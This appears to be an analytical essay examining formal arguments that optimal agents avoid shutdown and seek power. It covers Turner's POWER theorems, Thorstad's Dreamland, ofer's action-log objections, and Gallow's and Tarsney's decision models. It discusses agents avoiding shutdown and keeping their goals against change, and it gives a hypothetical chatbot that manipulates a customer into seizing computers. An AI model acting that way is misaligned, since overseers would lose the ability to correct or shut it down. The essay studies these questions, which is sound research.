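Goals that favour entering a nine-state Dreamland do so because they assign one of its states more reward than anything outside. A goal of making paperclips assigns all nine states the same reward, whichever sheep the machine is counting, so adding nine thousand more would not change the choice. Dreamland attracts an agent only if the agent's goal can assign different rewards to the different things that happen there, and a designer who could make an agent strongly prefer one kind of sheep-counting could presumably make it prefer shutdown.

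The model also simply assumes that the agent can't leave Dreamland. A real machine that counts sheep has a power supply that someone can cut. If we add an "off" state that the agent can enter from any of the nine, then nine tenths of the ways to assign ten different rewards to the ten states favour staying out of it. The incentive to avoid shutdown therefore returns inside Dreamland, and the arrangement is safe only if nothing the agent does there can affect the people who control the power.

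These weaknesses do not save the counting argument, because Thorstad claims only that Dreamland is a remedy if counts over states predict what agents will do. The reasons to doubt that real agents would go to Dreamland are also reasons to doubt that they would avoid a single shutdown state. Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them, which is another reason to doubt the counting argument.

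The reply that agents would value the states alike preserves more of the mathematical result than Thorstad allows. The theorems still apply to the merged fork, where they again favour survival three to one. But states that an agent values alike must also be merged when the agent survives. If an agent also values A and B alike, only three distinct endings remain, and the share that favours survival falls to 2/3. If it values A, B and C alike, the share falls to 1/2. A defender of the original verdict therefore needs a reason to think that goals draw more distinctions among futures in which the agent is running than among futures in which it is off or dreaming. That is plausible for many tasks, since a running machine can produce many different results that people care about, but it is a claim about goals that the theorems do not establish.

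### States that are nearly alike

The reply can work even if the agent does not value the Dreamland states exactly alike. Exact equivalence is fragile because any difference in reward separates two states. As an alternative, Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, discuss measuring how far apart two states are with metrics based on bisimulation.

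In the fork, small differences in reward among the Dreamland states can make entering Dreamland optimal for noticeably more goals. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C, and a common value for Dreamland, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the reward of each Dreamland state differs from the common value by its own random amount, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. With nine Dreamland states, entering Dreamland is optimal for about 33% of goals, compared with 25% if the states all have exactly the same reward.

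Adding more states raises this figure to at most about 35%, because no state is worth more than 0.1 above the common value. Even with unlimited states in Dreamland, half of all goals would favour it only if individual states could exceed the common value by about a quarter of the whole range of rewards. So if the agent values the harmless states similarly enough, splitting shutdown into more of them never overturns the incentive to avoid them.

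### What fixes the states of a model

Turner had already answered a related worry in a short essay, *MDPs are not subjective*. Several people had told him that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling decisions. By their reasoning, the "game over" state that Pac-Man enters when a ghost catches him could just as well be modelled as five googolplex different states that look alike to us.

Turner answers that a modeller can't simply declare that there are five googolplex "game over" states. An agent's designers choose how to encode its observations and actions, and those encodings, together with the rules of the game, determine the states. If the agent receives game screens, there are as many "game over" states as there are distinct "game over" screens. The claim about five googolplex states is therefore a claim about the encoding, which anyone can check, and it is false for Pac-Man. Turner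 adds that it is also a claim about goals, because it implies that we could in theory specify reward functions that distinguish all those states. He concedes that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

A commenter on the same essay, posted elsewhere as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, argued that this only moves the subjectivity into the choice of encoding. Someone could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then offer no more options than going left. Turner replied that an agent's design is an empirical matter and that there need not be one correct encoding. To make a prediction, one considers the environment, the encodings designers might use, and the goals they would probably assign with each one. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding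 would make little difference in practice, but said he was not yet claiming it.

This rules out a Dreamland that exists only in someone's description of an ordinary shutdown, but not Thorstad's, because he imagines designers who build the extra states into the problem. If the agent's inputs show which sheep it is counting, the nine states are real by Turner's own test, and the reversal follows.

An agent's inputs can also distinguish states that are equivalent under its goals. If a camera registers the colour of a shutdown light, the agent has two "off" states, but a goal about paperclips still rewards both equally. Defining states by the encoding makes the count objective, but it includes distinctions that few agents may care about. Using only the distinctions that matter to an agent's goals avoids this problem, but it requires knowing those goals, which counting states was meant to make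 unnecessary.

### The principle of indifference

Philosophers have long known a similar difficulty with the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. If we describe a hidden ball as either red or not red, the rule gives red a probability of 1/2. If we list the possibilities as red, blue and green, it gives 1/3. The result can also depend on which quantity we measure. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, spreading probability evenly over the possible lengths gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is under half a metre, but spreading it evenly over the possible volumes of the same cubes gives 1/8.

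The theorems only count goals, so the principle is applied when someone turns the count into an expectation. Turner and colleagues do this when they write that, "in the absence of prior information", one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking under their conditions. If all permutations of a goal are equally likely, splitting shutdown into nine endings raises the probability that an agent will favour shutdown from 1/4 to 3/4. If the split only describes the same machine in more detail, the probability changes without any new evidence about what the agent wants.

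In the theorems, the agent's encoding determines how the possibilities are divided, whereas the example of the ball includes no fact about the agent that does this. However, two agents in the same building can have different encodings, and an encoding that stores the agent's past steps divides the endings much more finely than one that does not.

Another commenter on Turner's essay, ofer, proposed giving more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. Nine unrelated rewards for nine kinds of sheep-counting take longer to describe than one reward for all of them, so this weighting would probably move the share that avoids Dreamland back towards 3/4. Turner answered that his definitions allow any distribution over goals, including one weighted this way. The prediction about Dreamland then depends on how much of the weight falls on goals that treat its states alike, which can't be determined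 by counting the states.

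## Recording the agent's whole history in the state

Dreamland gave the agent new places to go. A designer can also multiply a model's states without changing the physical world or what the agent can do in it, by storing a log of the agent's past actions in every state. Different routes then never end in the same state, so the model's graph becomes a tree.

### Four steps with a log

Suppose a machine acts four times, each time choosing left or right. On the first step, left shuts the machine down and right keeps it running. On each of the three later steps, a running machine drops a marble into its left or right dish. Once off, it does nothing, whichever action the model assigns to it. The machine is far-sighted and cares only about the final state.

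Without a log, a machine that survives has four possible endings, with 0, 1, 2 or 3 marbles in the left-hand dish, and a machine that shuts down has one. If the five endings have different values, survival is best for 4/5 of the permutations of those values.

Adding a log that stops at shutdown strengthens the incentive to survive. Dropping marbles left, right, right used to give the same ending as dropping them right, left, right, but the log makes these two different endings. A surviving machine can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different logs, while shutdown produces one, so 8/9 of the permutations favour survival. By Turner and Tadepalli's result, at least eight times as many goals in every orbit favour survival as favour shutdown.

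If the log keeps growing after shutdown, it records three more actions that have no effect, so shutdown and survival each have 8 possible logs. Changing the first entry from left to right pairs each shutdown log with a survival log. Swapping the values within these pairs turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours survival, and vice versa, so every orbit contains equally many goals of each kind. This removes the tendency at every discount rate, because the two halves of the tree have the same shape.

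| What the state records | Endings after survival | Endings after shutdown | Share favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles, and whether the machine is on | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Also a log that stops at shutdown | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| A log that runs one step longer | 8 | 2 | 4/5 |
| A log that runs two steps longer | 8 | 4 | 2/3 |
| A log that runs to the end | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

The shares are for goals that give every ending a different value. Each extra step recorded after shutdown doubles the number of shutdown endings, even though the machine is equally inert in all five rows.

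### The blog and the chatbot

Turner wrote *MDPs are not subjective* partly in answer to an example of this kind, which came from ofer, the commenter who proposed giving more weight to simpler goals. A student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. ofer concluded that every state then has the same POWER. (In a tree of finite depth, this is true only of states at the same depth. For the machine with the full log and uniform rewards, POWER is 8/9 after the first step, then 4/5, 2/3 and finally 1/2, whatever the agent does.)

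In the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Adam objected that the choice of encoding is subjective, but he thought designers' own needs would exclude the blog. Designers want a model simple enough to use, which counts against logging everything, and detailed enough to perform well, which counts against modeling Pac-Man with three states.

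A second example from ofer is harder to exclude, because the log is the agent's ordinary input. A chatbot acts as a salesperson in a single conversation with a customer, and its state is all the text both have written so far. ofer asked whether this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, POWER is constant, because even if an offensive first message drives the customer away, the chatbot can still write any continuation, and each continuation is a different state.

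This equality also requires the customer's replies to be predictable. Suppose the chatbot has one message left to send, with two possible wordings, and a customer who has stayed will answer either wording in one of two equally likely ways. Each finished transcript's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the customer has left, the chatbot can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. If the customer has stayed, each wording's expected reward is the mean of two transcripts' rewards, and the higher of these two means averages 37/60. The chatbot has slightly more POWER after losing the customer because it then controls the whole transcript.

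Turner agreed that POWER is constant in ofer's example and saw no problem with that, since he could find no means in this setting that most goals favour. ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that one has to argue for instrumental convergence in each environment, and that no agent is more capable than an optimal one. If the state contains only text, resources don't appear in the model, so an optimal policy has no reason to acquire them. (He added that this conclusion does not cover the risks from whatever a trained system has actually learned.)

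ofer then described a different model, where the state gives the position of every atom in an Earth-like world and the chatbot's text appears in that world by magic. Turner replied that nothing in such a world can stop the text from appearing, so the agent can neither gain nor lose power. If each sequence of strings leads to its own state, the graph has the same shape as one in which the agent just writes strings into numbered slots. Most goals can't favour taking over the world in one model unless they favour the corresponding strings in the other, and he thought that absurd.

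But ofer was considering one particular goal, maximising the customer's payments. If some string would make the customer start a process that seized most of the world's computers and secured the payments, an optimal policy would send that string or one at least as good. Both can be right, because two graphs of the same shape give the same counts, and one goal can still favour a takeover when most goals on that graph do not.

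### Goals that ignore the log

ofer had a more general objection. Take any environment, however complex, and add a logger that affects nothing and only records the agent's actions. The graph becomes a tree, and the majority of goals that favoured survival disappears. It makes no sense, ofer argued, that such a device could stop the instrumental convergence thesis from applying.

Turner conceded that most goals over the enlarged states favour no particular kind of action. However, we can still define any goal that depends only on the physical state on the tree, where it gives the same reward to any two states that differ only in their logs. The share of these goals that favour avoiding shutdown is the same as before. Turner's point is that these goals are a narrow and highly structured class among all the goals one can define over the tree.

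The machine with marbles shows how few of the goals in an orbit depend only on the physical ending. In the tree with the full log, a goal with a different value for each of the five physical endings assigns one value to all 8 shutdown logs. Among the survival logs, it assigns a second value to the 3 logs that leave one marble on the left, a third to the 3 that leave two, and a separate value to each of the remaining 2. These values can be arranged over the 16 logs in 14,414,400 distinct ways, and only 4 of those arrangements depend on the physical ending alone. The orbit splits evenly between survival and shutdown because almost all the goals in it depend on the order of the marbles or on which buttons the machine would have pressed after shutdown.

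This answers part of ofer's objection. For any goal that ignores the log, adding or forgetting the log leaves the best physical behaviour unchanged and alters only the count, as merging the Dreamland states does. But ofer is right that the count can change without any agent's behaviour changing.

They also disagreed about how often real environments contain such a log. ofer imagined a robot in a room with a security camera, where the footage is part of the state and records the robot's actions. Turner replied that the robot can no longer affect the footage once it is destroyed, so the usual argument for avoiding death applies, whereas ofer's logger "supernaturally" goes on recording the actions of an agent that has been blown up. ofer answered that one could put the robot in a small box instead of destroying it, so that its actions still left traces but affected nothing outside. ofer also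 argued that any deterministic world whose physics can run backwards already contains a log, because one can infer the agent's past actions from the present state, except where several actions produce the same transition.

That exception applies when the machine is off, because its outputs move nothing and left and right produce the same transition. Reversible physics therefore preserves a log of everything the machine did while running and adds nothing to that log after shutdown. This case is the second row of the table, where survival is favored eight to one. The robot in the box belongs in the last row, but it is still running and choosing, so it resembles an agent in Dreamland more than one that is off.

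### Goals over whole histories

Turner makes a related claim about agents that see only part of their environment and whose goals assign a value to an entire history. In his example, an agent watches a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does later changes what it sees.

When goals are defined over sequences of images, only one sequence follows death, while 10^196 follow a different first move, so nearly all permutations of any such goal favour staying alive, at least weakly. This changes when goals are defined over action-observation histories, which list the agent's actions as well as the images. A dead agent's actions still enter the history, so every first move leads to equally many histories, and as many permutations favour dying as favour any other first move.

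Turner compares the resulting behaviour to random twitching. Each agent still plans perfectly for its own goal, but the best actions vary across goals without any pattern. An observer who knew only that the agent was optimal could therefore predict nothing about its next move.

Letting goals depend on more of the history does not always weaken the incentive. In a version with four pixels, where a goal depends only on the final image and on whether the agent is alive, the agent can reach 16 endings by surviving and 1 by dying. If goals depend on the whole sequence of images, the ratio rises to about 3 × 10^29 to 1. If they also depend on the agent's actions, survival and death are tied. As with the machine, the result depends on whether the history can still branch after death.

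Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Turner quotes in the exchange with ofer, had explained why goals of this last kind can make any policy optimal. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 when the agent does what that policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. A robot that constantly twitches maximises one of these functions. If the state includes an action log, a reward function can do the same by giving 1 when the log begins with a chosen list of actions. Turner challenged ofer to find a reward function over ordinary Pac-Man states that makes it optimal for a far-sighted player to start by circling the level counterclockwise. He said that such functions exist but seem harder to specify.

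The usual reply is that agents are unlikely to have arbitrary goals over histories. Turner thought that the goals people would want to give an agent are "generally very structured", so the tendency to avoid shutdown should still appear in practice. Weighting goals by simplicity, as ofer proposed, also supports this reply, because an arbitrary goal over logs needs a separate entry for every log. The machine with marbles has only 16 logs, but 50 steps with two actions each produce about 10^15, so almost none of these goals has a short description.

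Favouring simple goals does not restore the majority without further assumptions, and Turner doubted it would have the effect ofer wanted. "The log begins with left" is as short as "the log begins with right", so among goals about the log alone, a preference for short descriptions gives survival no advantage. It helps only to the extent that it shifts weight towards goals about the physical world. Suppose half the weight falls on goals about marbles, which favour survival 4/5 of the time, and half on goals about the log, which favour it 1/2 of the time. The probability that a goal favours survival is then 65%.

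Giving simpler goals more weight can cancel even an eight-to-one majority. Suppose a goal favours shutdown and eight of its permutations favour survival. Suppose also that the shortest description of each permuted goal is the original goal's description plus three bits to specify which of the eight permutations to apply. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, the eight permuted goals together weigh no more than the original.

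### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow reaches the same issue from decision theory. He considers Sia, a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing, and represents a desire as numbers assigned to "worlds", the ways things might be for all she knows. If two different acts could lead to the same world, Sia faces a small-world decision. If no two acts could, usually because each world includes which act she chose, she faces a grand-world decision.

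We can treat each complete plan for the marble machine as one act. Without a log, several plans lead to the same marbles in the same dishes, so the decision is a small-world one. Adding the full log gives each plan a different outcome, which makes the decision a grand-world one.

Gallow proves several propositions about one-off decisions, in which Sia makes only one choice. Proposition 1 holds in both kinds of world. If options A and B differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires make A more rational than B, and infinitely many make B more rational than A. For example, A is more rational if Sia assigns the same value to every world in a set that A makes more probable than B does, and a lower value to all other worlds. If the set has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, and Sia values its members at 10 and everything else at 0, A has an expected utility of 6 and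 B has 5.

According to Proposition 2, for any available act, infinitely many desires make that act better than every alternative. This result requires a grand world. The construction ranks all the worlds in which Sia performs the act above all the others, much like a reward for a log that begins with the right entries. In a small world, the result can fail, for example if Sia has an act certain to bring about each world and a gamble that might bring about any of them. The gamble can't be better than every certain act, because one of those acts secures her favourite world. In a grand world, she might prefer the gamble because she would rather not know what is coming.

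As Gallow says, neither proposition threatens the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns what is likely. He therefore samples Sia's desires at random under three main conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy her desires equally well.
- For each world, values above that common average are as likely as values equally far below it.
- Learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values others.

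Under these conditions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, in both kinds of world (Proposition 3). The difference between the two expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetric about the same average. The weights add up to zero, so the difference is symmetric about zero. So no act in a one-off decision is more likely than not to be the single best one, however many acts there are, because the best act must beat every rival, and an act beats any given rival only half the time.

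For grand worlds, Proposition 5 shows that Sia chooses each of n available acts with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). This minimum is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. With three acts A, B and C, A beats B half the time. Learning that A beats B is, if anything, evidence that A has a high expected utility, so the chance that A also beats C is still at least half, and the chance that A beats both is at least a quarter. A's probability is close to this minimum if its consequences are spread over so many worlds that its expected utility is nearly always average, while B and C each lead to a single world. A is then best only when both B and C fall below average.

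These results don't contradict the eight-to-one majority for survival. If Sia had to choose between one particular surviving plan and shutting down, the two would be equally likely under Proposition 3. But an agent that survives with eight plans still open can choose the best of them, and in his separate treatment of sequential decisions, Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. One commenter called the non-sequential results irrelevant to instrumental convergence and complained that none of the paper's models included actions like the ones on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that he meant to prove things about every model, not a particular one. He defended random sampling as his reading of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent could have any final goal, and asked critics who rejected his distribution to suggest a better one.

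### Whether real decisions are grand

Gallow concentrates on grand worlds because "the real world is a grand world" and real agents therefore face grand-world decisions. He gives the example of an agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi and is deciding whether to take a break to repurpose the atoms of humanity. He writes that we should not assume away the possibility that it would rather keep calculating.

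The illustration requires a grand world only if the agent cares about the calculating itself, or about having taken a break, as well as about the number of digits. If the agent only wants as many digits as possible by a certain date, a small world that lists just the number of digits is enough, because taking a break reduces the number of digits at the end.

Whether outcomes include the agent's history affects one of the simplest arguments for survival, that an agent that stays on can usually switch itself off later. In Tarsney's framework, decision trees end in outcomes, and the same outcome can appear at the end of several branches. The agent ranks its options by the best prospect each one offers, without regard to its own past choices. An option that offers every prospect another does, and more, is therefore at least as good under every utility function. So if being off tomorrow is the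 same outcome as being off today, staying on is never worse. But if outcomes include the agent's history, being off today and being off tomorrow are different outcomes, and some goals favour only the first.

It is hard to deny that the world contains facts about what an agent has done, but Gallow's random sampling over grand worlds does more than allow Sia to care about them. It draws the value of each world independently from a continuous range, so two worlds that differ in a single past action have the same value with probability zero. A pure paperclip maximiser, the kind of agent that made people worry about instrumental convergence, values all worlds with the same number of paperclips equally, so the probability of drawing one is zero.

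Ignoring history altogether is also unrealistic. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A model whose states recorded only his wealth could not represent that preference. But a person who objects to robbery objects to robberies in general and does not assign an unrelated value to each possible sequence of actions in a robbery.

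Goals that depend on only a few features of the past give results between the extremes. Suppose the machine's log runs to the end, but goals distinguish only whether the machine is on, how many marbles are in the left-hand dish, and which action the log shows for the second step. Survival then has six distinguishable endings and shutdown has two, so if all eight have different values, 3/4 of the permutations favour survival. Gallow's argument establishes that a model should allow goals to depend on what the agent did. But the share of permutations that favour survival depends on how much of the history goals distinguish, and the fact that the real world is grand does not determine how much they distinguish.

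## Adding chance, costs and trade-offs between options

The marble machine could predict exactly where each plan would end. Most real choices only change how likely different outcomes are, and an attempt to gain power can be costly or fail. Tarsney examines how much instrumental convergence remains when any option may have an uncertain outcome.

He represents a situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance selects one with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, and there must be at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each choice point, so it gives every outcome a probability. This set of probabilities is called a lottery. The agent's options at a given position are the lotteries it can still obtain from there, like visit distributions in an MDP. The agent may also choose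 randomly between strategies, so any mixture of two available lotteries is available too.

A goal assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0.5 and C is worth 0, a lottery with a 50% chance of A, a 30% chance of B and a 20% chance of C has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. An earlier essay, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, linked the MDP theorems to preferences among lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (the "VNM" in the title) showed that suitably consistent preferences among lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. The essay concludes that most such preference orderings favour power-seeking in the situations the theorems cover, just as most utility functions do.

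Tarsney calls a goal randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations.
- Every region in the space of possible goals has some probability, however small.
- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent has in effect no goal.

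He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. In each case, an agent with a random goal chooses between two positions, picking at random if it is indifferent. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

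### Four ways to have more power

The simplest way for an agent to gain power is to keep every lottery it had and add others, which Tarsney calls inclusion. Suppose one position lets the agent obtain A or B for certain, and another lets it obtain A, B or C. An agent whose favourite is C takes the larger position, and any other agent is indifferent. If the utilities all differ, C is the favourite a third of the time. Indifferent agents take the larger position half the time, so the overall probability of taking it is 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3.

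Inclusion is strictly convergent. The larger set is no worse for any goal, and for any lottery found only in the larger set, some goal ranks it above everything in the smaller set. Small changes to that goal don't alter this ranking, so the larger set is strictly better for a region of goals that has positive probability.

Survival fits this pattern if a surviving agent can get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information also fits it. Suppose one of two buttons produces A and the other B, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Pressing either button gives even odds of A and B. If the agent can first look at the wiring for free, it can get A for certain or B for certain, and it can still get even odds by ignoring what it saw. Tarsney relates this to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

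Inclusion does not guarantee absolute convergence because the extra lotteries may be useless to a particular agent. Interiority solves this problem by requiring the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose an agent faces even odds among A, B and C, and a better position would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The improvement is worth a quarter of the difference between the value of the agent's favourite outcome and the average value of all three. That is zero only if the agent values all three equally, so a random agent chooses the better position with probability 1. The general proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which interiority always allows. Money, energy and computing power would count as power in this sense if they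 helped with every possible end, though Tarsney concedes that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

Both relations require the more powerful position to offer every lottery that the weaker one does. Real choices rarely meet this requirement, because almost any action removes some option. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after permuting the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with states. Under permuted inclusion, position A confers at least as much power as position B if some relabelling of the outcomes turns every lottery that B offers into one that A offers.

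The swap argument from the two rooms shows that this ranking is weakly convergent. A random goal is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. But the ranking is not strictly convergent, even when the copy comes with lotteries to spare. In Tarsney's example, the agent can go up or down:

| Choice | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
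|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into one of the two lower ones, so going down offers a swapped copy of the upper lottery plus an extra lottery. C has the same chance in all three lotteries, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers A or B. It goes up if it prefers A and down if it prefers B, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery gives B a higher chance than the copy does, so it helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

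If the larger set surrounds the copy, a condition called permuted interiority, convergence is strict again. Suppose that staying put gives outcomes A, B and C chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Leaving swaps the chances of A and B, giving 30%, 50% and 20%. It also lets the agent reduce all three chances by a fifth and add the freed 20 percentage points to any one outcome. There are six ways to assign utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to the outcomes. With the swap alone, leaving would be better for three of them, and with the added control it is better for four. The additional case assigns 1 to C, 0.5 to A and 0 to B. Staying is then worth 0.45, the swap alone is worth 0.35, and the swap with 20 points moved to C is worth 0.48.

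The proof shows that such goals always exist. Some goals value the original set and its copy equally, and an agent with one of these goals gains by leaving, because the larger set contains something slightly better than the copy. If we adjust the goal slightly in favour of staying, the agent prefers the original to the copy but still prefers to leave. There is a region of goals like this, which gives leaving a majority where goals would otherwise split evenly. That majority can be small. If the agent could shrink the chances by only a tenth, the six permutations above would split three to three, and the majority for leaving would have to come from other goals.

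### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. A numerical measure of power would rank every pair, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict choice for every distribution that meets his conditions.

His proof compares two kinds of control over three possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, after which the other two are equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and two at 0.

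| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The veto and the boost both treat the three outcomes alike, so permuting a goal doesn't change which of them it favours. Every goal in the easily pleased orbit favours the veto, and every goal in the hard-to-please orbit favours the boost. A distribution concentrated on either orbit satisfies the symmetry condition, and spreading a tiny probability over all other goals satisfies the remaining conditions. So whichever position a ranking puts higher, some permitted distribution makes a random agent very likely to choose the other. Ranking the two equal also fails, because neither distribution makes them equally likely.

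Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, the highest probability an agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. The veto scores about 0.69 on this measure and the boost 0.65, yet a hard-to-please agent prefers the boost. Averaging over a distribution of goals, as POWER does, also gives a complete ranking, but only for that distribution. The veto is better whenever the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best, which happens two thirds of the time if the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

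An observer therefore needs to know something about the agent's goals, though not which outcomes it likes. It may be enough to know whether the agent finds most outcomes nearly ideal, and so mainly wants protection from a few bad ones, or finds most nearly worthless, and so wants to make a few good ones more likely. Without knowing this, we can't tell how the incentive to seek power will change when the environment gives the agent control over good outcomes in place of control over bad ones, or the reverse.

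### Acts that leave less to chance

Gallow gets more definite predictions by assuming more about goals. In the grand-world decisions of the previous section, no two acts can lead to the same world. He now supposes that the value Sia places on each world is an independent draw from the same bell curve. By his Proposition 4, acts that leave less to chance are then more likely to be her best option. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities it gives to each world. The result is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.5 for an even gamble among four.

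The reason is the same averaging that made shutdown optimal less often when it came with a random coloured light. A gamble's value is an average over several worlds, so it is seldom very high, and an act with two or more alternatives must have a higher value than all of them to be optimal.

In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses among three acts. The first has a certain consequence, the second is a coin toss between two worlds, and the third is an even gamble among four. The probabilities that she chooses each act are about 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively.

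This bias does not obviously favour the items on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests that Sia would leave more to chance by improving her own cognition, because she can't tell in advance what she would choose afterwards. If she is a novel and disruptive agent, staying alive may also leave more to chance than dying, in which case the bias would count against survival.

The strength of the penalty for unpredictability depends heavily on the assumption that the values of worlds are independent. If Sia values all the worlds in which she calculates many digits of pi about equally, not knowing which of them will come about hardly narrows the range of values her plan might have. The penalty then nearly disappears. Several commenters on the draft of the paper objected to the independence assumption, arguing that similar worlds should have similar values.

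### Choices that keep later choices open

When decisions come in sequence, Gallow distinguishes two ways of being rational. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its first move accordingly. In one of his examples, a resolute Sia can expect to end up with 99 paperclips, while a sophisticated Sia ends up with 9 because she gives up 90 to avoid learning something that would change her later choice.

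Resolute and sophisticated agents both tend to keep their options open. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. Only one of her five possible plans involves taking the first prize, so if her desires are equally likely to favour each plan, a resolute Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 4/5. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other four, and she also waits with a probability of 4/5. Gallow warns that the two probabilities may differ in other cases.

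A similar comparison favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, she is indifferent under the half of her possible desires that favour *a* and wants to keep her desires under the half that favour *b*. If she also cares whether her desires change, she compares one world in which they change with the better of two in which they don't. If the values she assigns to these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he allows that in some situations changing one's desires is the best way to satisfy them.

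A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game stops after ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. A resolute Sia who is equally likely to favour any plan therefore plays the first round with a probability of 10/11, even though playing all ten would kill her about 84% of the time. This result depends on Sia caring how many rounds she plays. If she cared only about whether she was alive at the end, she would choose the safe option under the half of her possible desires that favour life.

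A commenter on the online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* raised a further objection about first moves. In a world that runs for a million steps, an agent could improve its technology early and so have larger effects later, and the commenter expected most random desires to favour doing so. Gallow replied that two biases work in opposite directions. More plans may begin with the improvement, which favours it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

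The commenter then compared two plans. One makes a million small changes to the world, while the other begins by improving technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. The commenter wrote that random desires may be equally likely to favour either plan, but that almost all the best plans could still begin by improving technology. The commenter added that the improvement would still be an advantage if nothing were left to chance and the number of actions stayed the same, so that neither bias applied. Whether that is right depends on how the desires value similar worlds. Suppose a machine has two turns to move a dial that reads 0. It can move the dial up or down by 1 on each turn, or spend the first turn building a lever and then move the dial up or down by 10. Without the lever the final reading is −2, 0 or 2, and with the lever it is −10 or 10. If the values of the five readings are independent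 draws, building the lever is best only 2/5 of the time. If the machine wants the reading to be as high as possible, or as low as possible, building the lever is always best. Greater reach is valuable when the machine prefers outcomes further in some direction, and independent sampling very rarely produces such goals.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Waiting for a better prize carried no penalty in the five-day game. Suppose waiting now reduces utility by 5 under every goal. If one prize is worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing, four of the five arrangements still favour waiting on the first day. If the prizes are worth 100, 99, 98, 97 and 0, four of the five favour taking the first prize, because the agent waits only when that prize is worth 0. A clear majority favoured waiting without the penalty, but with it, the majority's choice depends on the pr  izes' values. Even a much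 smaller penalty would have this effect, since the best four prizes could be closer in value.

An agent offered the prize worth 97 would still do better with the one worth 100. This illustrates Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue, as did his earlier example of becoming a billionaire. Similarly, a machine that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by first enhancing its mind or hoarding resources. Gallow complains that "will be incentivised" can mean either that success would help an agent or that the attempt is worth making, and that people often argue for the first and conclude the second.

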